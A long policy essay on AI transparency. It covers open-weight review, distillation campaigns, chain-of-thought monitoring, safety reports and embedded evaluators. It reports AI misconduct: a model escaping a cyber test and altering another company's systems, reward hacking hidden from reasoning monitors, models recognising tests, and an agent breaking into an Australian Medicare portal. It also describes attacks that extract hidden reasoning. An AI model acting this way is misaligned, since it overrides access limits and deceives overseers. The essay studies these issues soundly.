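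Officials presented the finished framework to leading companies on 4 August. It covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua added that the government might still review exempt models later if their capabilities improved sharply (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). Such a review could come after an open-weight model's weights were already public.

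The administration has not published the framework. When the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government has a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. The danger in telling the public which kinds of model the review covers is harder to see. Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

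### Should the review cover open models?

Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the exemption exists because reviewing safeguards achieves little when any user can remove them, and because the administration wants US companies to build more open models to compete with China's. A Washington Examiner commentary defends the exemption by arguing that the developer of a closed model controls the model, its safeguards and its release date, so reviewers have something definite to examine. Many people can modify an open-weight model after it is published.

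*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that they should still be reviewed. Meta's closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, got out of a cybersecurity test because of a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt the new model from testing that the old one would face just because Meta planned to publish its weights.

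MacCarthy answers the objection about removable safeguards by saying that people can strip them from closed models too, by fine-tuning or distillation. This understates the difference, because the developer of a closed model can detect some of these attempts and ban the users. A better reply is that reviewers can strip the safeguards themselves, measure what the model can then do, and advise on whether to publish it. That also answers the Washington Examiner's point, since before publication an open-weight model is as definite an object as a closed one. The order's sequence, in which the government gets access first and trusted partners follow, would also suit an open model. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in a similar way.

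### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. It examines three companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

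The chairmen found that Chinese models are already common in the US economy but hard to track, because a company can download one without dealing with its developer. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen also concluded that much of China's progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, that Beijing is deliberately making others dependent on its technology, and that the risks are growing.

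The committees compare the trend to the spread of Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. Their case studies support the comparison only in part. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. The committees accept that running the models on US servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

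There is stronger evidence that companies can lose track of which models they are using. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Customers who don't know which model they are using can't assess its risks, which may include hidden flaws. Researchers cited in the report found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

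The chairmen's 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for tracing where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would also bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow waiver, from federal systems and contract work. Senator Tom Cotton has called for a similar ban covering agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. A bill of materials would directly address the tracing problem while leaving companies free to choose their models. American open models would reduce dependence on China, but they wouldn't reduce misuse, since a criminal can download an American model just as easily.

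### When the developer's control is the risk

A supplier that keeps control of its model can also worry a government. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

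A developer that keeps control over its model can repair safeguards and cut off criminals. Open weights remove that control, which appeals to a military that doesn't want suppliers to be able to interfere. According to IANS, one Chinese military project called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet. A government may therefore want developers to have less control over the models it buys and more over those everyone else uses.

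### What export controls can reach

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. They could stop a US developer from publishing weights, but US rules generally do not cover unclassified software or technology that its owner has already made public without restrictions. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration soon moved to rescind it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

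Chips are one such chokepoint, because a developer needs them to train the next model. American export controls do little to restrict weights that a Chinese company publishes from China. Z.ai was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, when it released GLM-5.3. The listing may have made chips harder for Z.ai to buy, but it didn't stop anyone, including Americans, from downloading the model.

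### China's undecided balance

China could do more than the United States to limit the release of Chinese models. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also demanded "security and controllability" in that speech, which some observers took as a commitment to open weights whatever the risk. China's rules on generative AI also give equal emphasis to development and security, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

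*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicts that China's most powerful models will not stay freely downloadable. The House chairmen's note reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to them, and that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that imposes this requirement would also lose its EU exemption. If China did stop releasing its most powerful models openly, foreign companies would keep the ones they had already downloaded but would have to find their next ones elsewhere.

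### Comparing the options

| Option | What it protects | What it fails to reach |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Access, competition, research and private use | Misuse of dangerous models |
| Testing all capable models before release | Early warning for governments and defenders | Developers abroad who refuse; dangers that the tests miss |
| Tiered release, with more limits on more dangerous models | Open access to weaker models, and time to prepare for stronger ones | Developers outside the government's jurisdiction |
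| Ban on Chinese models in government work | Government data and systems | Criminals, most private companies and dangerous models from other countries |
| General ban on particular open models | Businesses that might adopt an unsafe model | Criminals who already have copies, and hosts abroad |

A general ban on open-weight models would mainly restrict people who obey the law, as Amodei and others have argued. MacCarthy, who would ban models that fail a safety assessment, responds that governments outlaw many things that criminals still do. The US can regulate Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, so a ban would make a dangerous model harder to find and run, which would probably deter amateurs. A well-funded criminal group could still use its own machines or a foreign host, and such groups may be the most capable of serious attacks.

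The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It had earlier proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. The assessment would help a hospital decide whether to install the model and a software company decide what to repair first, but it would come too late to affect the release.

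*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the EU, US, Chinese and British approaches, found no widely adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiered release, in which a rigorous risk assessment before release determines how open a model can be. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is a partial version of this, since it adds duties but does not forbid release.

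Pre-release testing deserves priority because tiered release and a ban on dangerous models both depend on it. Without tests, a government can sort models only by rough measures such as training compute or country of origin, and neither shows whether a model can build a working exploit. Testing also harms competition less than a ban does, though the expense and delay will burden a start-up more than Google.

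It remains hard to make foreign developers take part. MacCarthy would make compliance with US safety rules a condition of access to the US market and use that condition as leverage in talks with China. The US has limited leverage over a company that gives its weights away, because people can download them without the company selling anything in America. It would have more leverage over a developer that earns money from American customers through a hosted service or a commercial licence.

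## Should developers reveal how a model reasons and works inside?

Tests before release measure what a model does but give less evidence about why. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test may behave differently afterwards. A developer can help overseers understand the causes of a model's behaviour by showing its chain of thought, giving evaluators access to its internals, or publishing the developer's own interpretability research. Each also gives something useful to rivals or attackers.

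### Who learns what

Showing the chain of thought helps the people who rely on a model's answers. A programmer reading it may notice that an AI agent has misread an instruction and stop it before it deletes anything. But rivals can train their own models on the same text. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) points out that the text may also expose the developer's hidden instructions or private details from the user's documents.

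An evaluator with access to a model's internals can compare the activity inside the model with what the model writes. For example, the activity might suggest that the model has recognised that it is being tested, even though its written reasoning never mentions a test. The public learns only what the contract allows the evaluator to publish. Rivals learn almost nothing unless somebody steals the weights from the evaluator, in which case they get the whole model. Evaluators can avoid that risk by working on the developer's own machines.

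Researchers, including those at rival companies, can use published interpretability methods to check their own models. But findings about a model's internals can also help people weaken its safeguards.

Most of the recent fighting has been over the chain of thought.

### Why visible reasoning helps a rival

Suppose a rival asks a strong model for 17 × 24 and gets 408. Training on that question and answer teaches the rival's own model, called the student, little more than a single fact. If the strong model also shows that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, the student can learn a procedure that also works for 17 × 26.

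Language models learn by predicting the next token, so a model trained on written reasoning learns from each token which step comes next, while a bare answer gives it only a few tokens to learn from. A rival can therefore collect another model's reasoning on thousands of problems, discard the examples with wrong answers, and train its own model to write the reasoning before the answer. On a new problem, the rival's model then writes similar steps, and each step makes the next one easier to get right.

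*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured how much a stronger model's reasoning helps in training agents that carry out tasks on websites. The researchers trained student models on records of the stronger model's work, with its reasoning complete, shortened or removed.

| Reasoning in the training data | Student's success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
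| Cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8% |
| None | 33.6% |

Training on complete reasoning raised the student model's score by about eight percentage points. Training on shortened reasoning was worse than using none, perhaps because the student learned to stop mid-thought. When the researchers gave the teacher model a larger thinking budget, its student scored only 24.4%. They suspect that the teacher did more of its thinking out of sight and wrote down only a summary.

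OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security work. Student models trained on exact reasoning beat those trained on high-level summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

### The campaigns of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when competitors distil those models without permission, and in February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence of competitors doing so.

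In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* notes that MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. The companies bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

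OpenAI reported that Chinese groups had used ChatGPT's outputs to try to recreate the whole process of training a model. A disclosure quoted by Just Security describes DeepSeek employees writing code to collect outputs from US models and using third-party routers to hide their access and get around OpenAI's restrictions. Google's threat intelligence team described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning.

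A later campaign targeted hidden reasoning more directly. It began in the first week of July, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model would reproduce reasoning it was supposed to keep hidden, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link.

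### How well do the countermeasures work?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, estimated that new methods, including tighter limits on access to Claude's reasoning, had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

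OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In OpenAI's own simulated attacks, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei describes two of the defences. An attacker can trick an agent into copying its reasoning into a request to an outside tool, so OpenAI now scans such requests before the user can see them. OpenAI also discards the hidden reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, which stops an attacker from rewriting the conversation and then asking the model to explain its earlier reasoning.

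These are large improvements, but the figures measure how much text leaks, while rivals care about how much their models learn from it. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and OpenAI's 0.2% is a rate per attempt. At that rate, a campaign of 16 million attempts, as many as the exchanges Anthropic counted, would succeed 32,000 times. Zhang and colleagues collected less than a third as many examples, 10,000, from each model they tried to copy. OpenAI would probably ban most of the accounts long before then, so detecting whole campaigns matters as much as the success rate of one attack.

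Rivals can also learn from a model without seeing its hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues took a weak model that shows its reasoning and trained a second model to reconstruct that reasoning from the weak model's answers and summaries. They then gave the second model the answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning. The second model generated detailed reasoning to fit them, and the researchers trained student models on the result. One student model scored 31.6% on a set of maths, physics and chemistry problems, compared with 19.7% when trained on the weak model's own reasoning. The generated reasoning did not have to match GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning to be useful.

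In another of their results, a student based on Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 52.4% on a maths test after training on invented reasoning, against 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. But Meta had reported about 52% for the unmodified model on a larger version of that test, so much of the difference may be damage done by training on summaries and answers. The experiments show that hiding reasoning makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. Because the students had only seven or eight billion parameters, the experiments don't show that a frontier developer could close its gap this way.

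### What users lose

Users pay for reasoning tokens that they can't read. O'Shei argues that users need to see them, because the chain of thought often contains the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. If nobody can see that sign, the process runs for longer before anyone steps in. The delay is a serious problem for a company whose agents can delete files or send money, but a minor one for somebody asking for a recipe.

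Most developers that hide a model's reasoning offer a summary. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries have a median length of about 592 tokens and are roughly a quarter as long as the original reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that summarising can introduce false statements and obscure key steps, so a summary may mislead users about the mistake they were looking for.

The same paper proposes altering the reasoning so that it stays readable but is less useful for training a student model. Its method targets the sentences that most influence the model's answer, and student models trained on the altered text did worse. This is an ingenious way to protect a product, but it looks worse for oversight than a summary because it alters the sentences an investigator would most want to read. A developer using it would at least have to keep an unaltered copy for its monitors and for outside evaluators.

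### When reasoning has to look good

Developers also use the chain of thought to monitor their own models. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads it for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to write code that passes the tests without completing the task. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing.

Showing the reasoning to customers gives the developer a motive to tidy it up, since raw reasoning can be rambling, rude or alarming. The easiest way is to reward presentable reasoning during training. DeepSeek did a mild version of this with R1, a 2025 model that shows its reasoning. It rewarded the model for keeping to one language, because people found mixed languages hard to read, and accepted slightly worse performance. That probably made the reasoning easier to monitor too, but penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals is much riskier.

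Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

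Suppose the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start and 1,260 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed about four times as many hacks, and the drop in suspicious language would have made the model look better behaved.

The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

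No customers were reading the reasoning in this run, so it isn't evidence that showing reasoning to customers by itself makes a model less candid. The danger arises if a developer responds to complaints about unpleasant reasoning by training the model to make it more pleasant. A developer could show raw reasoning without doing this, although the temptation grows each time users share an embarrassing example. Hiding the reasoning doesn't guarantee honesty either, since the model left out 11.2% of its hacks at the start of the run.

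It is safer to avoid training the raw reasoning, let monitors read it, and have a separate model write a summary for users. OpenAI gave a similar justification in 2024 when it hid the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model. It did not want to train the chain of thought to please users or show them an untrained one.

Even if a developer never trains on the chain of thought, its reliability depends on the model being unable to shape its reasoning at will. Cheng observes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any other current model, according to a benchmark created after Google released the model. Developers should therefore still test how easily a model can disguise its reasoning.

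### Older results on leaky explanations

Well before chatbots had chains of thought that developers could hide, researchers worried that explaining a model's outputs could let others reconstruct the model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), by Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, studied explanations based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly.

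Explaining a model's output can reveal its secret formula. Suppose a bank scores applicants with the secret formula 3 × income − 2 × debt. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4 gets a score of 7. An outsider who sees the score but no explanation knows only that 5a + 4b = 7, where a and b are the secret weights. Many pairs fit, such as 3 and −2 or −1 and 3, so the outsider needs a second applicant's score to work out the formula. If the bank explains the score by giving its gradient, which is how much the score changes per unit of each input, the outsider gets the weights 3 and −2 directly. With 1,000 inputs, the outsider would need the scores of 1,000 suitably chosen applicants, but still only one explanation.

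Milli and colleagues proved that the number of gradients needed to reconstruct a simple neural network with one hidden layer depends on the size of that layer, not on how many inputs the network takes. In their experiments, attacks using gradients needed far fewer queries than attacks using predictions alone.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that explanations can also expose the training data. Training tends to make a model more confident about the records it has seen, which leaves them further from the boundary where its decision would flip. Gradient-based explanations contain clues to that distance, which an attacker can use to guess whether somebody's record was in the training data. If the data came from a cancer clinic, a correct guess could reveal that the person was a patient there.

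Both results come from models much smaller than today's chatbots, and neither applies directly to them. Users of commercial chatbots don't normally get gradients, and a chain of thought does not determine billions of parameters the way one gradient determines the bank's formula. The experiments on GPT-5.4 mini are a closer test of what can be extracted from a current model, and they copied some of its ability without recovering its parameters. The older work is more relevant to evaluators, who may well ask for gradients. It gives them another reason to do the analysis on the developer's machines and take away only the findings.

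### Security or commercial advantage?

Hiding a model's reasoning protects a developer's revenue as well as the public, so it is reasonable to suspect that developers cite security to keep competitors out. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 listed competitive advantage among the reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought.

The security argument is still reasonable. Anthropic worries that distilled models approach the frontier without comparable safeguards, and it says that Z.ai, also called Zhipu, distilled the hacking abilities of leading US models. Tests have found weak safeguards on Z.ai's models. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chris Meserole, head of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped shrink the US lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A shorter lead leaves defenders less time for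 repairs.

It is much less clear how much of the lost lead is due to distillation. Meserole's members include the companies whose models rivals are copying, and those companies say antitrust worries keep them from pooling what they know. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. Distillation can help a developer catch up quickly in an area where it has no training process of its own, but most distillation is a fairly benign way to clean up existing data. A count of exchanges doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

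If the benefits are that uneven, developers have a weaker security case for hiding a model's reasoning on every topic. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on Claude's outputs, which would have contained little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block it. If this is right, the filters provided much of the protection, and hiding Claude's reasoning on harmless topics such as tax returns mainly protects Anthropic's business.

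However, this explanation is a guess, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. Z.ai also seems to have acquired hacking abilities despite the filters, if Anthropic's accusation is correct. Hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, so a developer could fairly reply that it can't separate harmless coding lessons from dangerous ones, but it is hard to see how that reply would work for tax returns.

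Who a company allows to see a model's reasoning gives outsiders some evidence of its motives, which they can't observe directly. Vetted evaluators don't sell rival models, and a hospital running an agent on its own records needs the agent's reasoning to investigate mistakes. A developer worried mainly about security could show the raw text to both, with identity checks and a ban on using it to train models. Security is a weak justification for refusing even the evaluators.

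## How much of a safety assessment can be published?

Frontier developers usually publish a safety report when they release a model. The report describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it, which safeguards it has and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Developers can safely publish most of this information. The hard cases are details that would help an attacker, a rival, or a later model given the same test.

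### What readers can check

Capability results are usually the safest part of an assessment to publish. The scores AISI and CAISI published for Kimi K3 could help a hospital judge roughly how worried to be, but they gave criminals little useful information beyond which model to download. A transcript of a successful attack would help criminals far more.

Readers also need to see how the developer got from its results to its conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that a catastrophe was very unlikely but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anyone with the survey's questions and raw counts could catch a mistake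 like that, and publishing them would probably not help an attacker.

Weaknesses in safeguards are harder to publish. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported doing the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Readers need to know how serious such vulnerabilities are and whether the company has fixed them. Until it has, a step-by-step description would mainly help people trying to evade the monitors, or agents trained on the description.

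A developer can also reveal much about its security without publishing a map of its network. For example, it can report that an outside team tried to steal the weights and failed. Similarly, METR, an outside evaluator, disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. It believes they got nothing sensitive. Outside evaluators are evidently targets too, so every extra organisation that holds a full safety report adds some risk of a leak.

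### Why publishing a test can spoil it

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, the next model may have memorised them.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can solve 60% of questions of that kind without having seen the answers. If it has memorised the answers to 30 of them, it gets those 30 right, plus 60% of the other 70, which is 42. It scores 72 instead of 60, and no one can tell from the score alone that 12 of the points come from memorisation.

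Memorisation exaggerates the danger on a test of dangerous abilities, as probably happened when GLM-5.3 found flaws in code it had seen in training. On a test of good behaviour, it makes the model look safer than it is, which is more worrying. A model can learn to behave well in familiar scenarios without behaving well in general. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that the companies report. Published scenarios may also help a model recognise that it is being tested.

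Testers usually publish their method and a few sample questions but keep the rest secret, so that the questions don't end up in training data. They can also check for leaks by writing new questions of equal difficulty. If a model scores 72 on the old set and 60 on the new one, the old set has probably leaked. Some testers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but this fails if somebody copies the questions without the string.

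If test questions are secret, outsiders can't notice that one is ambiguous or that the answer key is wrong. An outside evaluator can check for these errors if the developer lets it see the whole test. Testers can publish a set of questions once they retire it, except for any that would teach readers something dangerous.

### How the law divides the audience

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must say what kind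 of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Under California's SB 53, a developer may not redact a bad result only to avoid embarrassment. But the law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, a broad category, and California does not routinely receive the unredacted reports. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services only summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Officials would look for an improper redaction only if someone suspected one. That person might be an employee, since SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers.

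New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including on redactions. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers less time to report incidents than California's law does, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, the regulator receives more of a safety assessment than the public does. Developers that sign the code send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, their safety framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may omit from the summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

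The AI Office can therefore compare the full report with the public summary, which Californian officials normally cannot do. That protects the public only if the office has enough skilled staff to do it. European readers may still not learn what the developer left out, because the code does not require developers to justify each redaction in public, as California does.

### Evaluators inside the companies

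Evaluators who work inside a company can read material the public can't see, and they can publish their own conclusions. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. It explains that Anthropic can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators get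 less access and more limited rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Each works on an agreed topic and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms and states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like".

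| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six staff | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected internal evaluations |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Payment | None | None, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
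| Independence | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic | OpenAI approves the staff; disputes can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The board committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, so someone other than OpenAI's managers can check the redactions, although the OpenAI Foundation is not really an outsider.

Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

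Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. They planned to look at training, evaluations and internal use. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a finding. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

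The dispute is a day or two old, and Apollo may still get more access. At least the public heard about it within three weeks of the launch. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. Without that right, readers might have mistaken a thin report in the spring for a thorough one.

Payment is a smaller problem than access. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need their fees. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

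Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

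Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges is right on this point. The claim that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it is less convincing, given METR's review of the February risk report. However, that review did Anthropic little harm, since METR agreed that the risk was very low. Nobody knows what would happen if a METR report put a major release at risk.

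### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers had an agent look into public spending on medicines. After trying different ways of getting the information, the agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. The portal holds non-sensitive information, and by late September investigators had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal data.

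OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing "misaligned model activity". It reported the breach to the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a general mailbox. The country's cyber security centre heard about it on 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

The government received its first warning between 72 and 101 days after the breach, depending on which day in June the breach happened. OpenAI had known for 10 to 40 days by then, while officials had no reason to search their logs or look for the same weakness elsewhere. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems might also have been compromised. An email from OpenAI in August would have let officials start checking those systems weeks earlier. The known damage was minor,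 but it could have been much worse if the agent had broken into patient records.

Announcing the breach publicly at once could also have been harmful, because other attackers might have tried the same route before anyone closed it. That is a good reason to delay a press release, but not to delay telling the system's owner, who has to make the repair.

Current reporting rules would have done little to help. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and the EU code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on the type of harm. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so it probably excludes the Medicare breach. Even if SB 53 had applied, the deadline would have fallen between 16 August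 and 15 September, so an email on 10 September might have been on time. The report would also have gone to California, and none of the three rules requires a developer to warn the foreign owner of a system that its agent broke into.

Deadlines that start at discovery also don't shorten the weeks an incident can go unnoticed. Ax Sharma, a security researcher quoted by Coker, thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government took to notice. A developer that rarely checks what its agents have been doing will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. A better rule would require regular checks as well as prompt notice to victims. Albanese has ordered an urgent review, which will consider new legislation.

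### Judging a redaction

A reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph can't tell whether the redaction protects the public or the company's reputation. The best evidence comes from somebody who has read both the full and redacted versions, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025. A list of what was removed also helps. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR employee Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said that none of these redactions had affected the conclusions.

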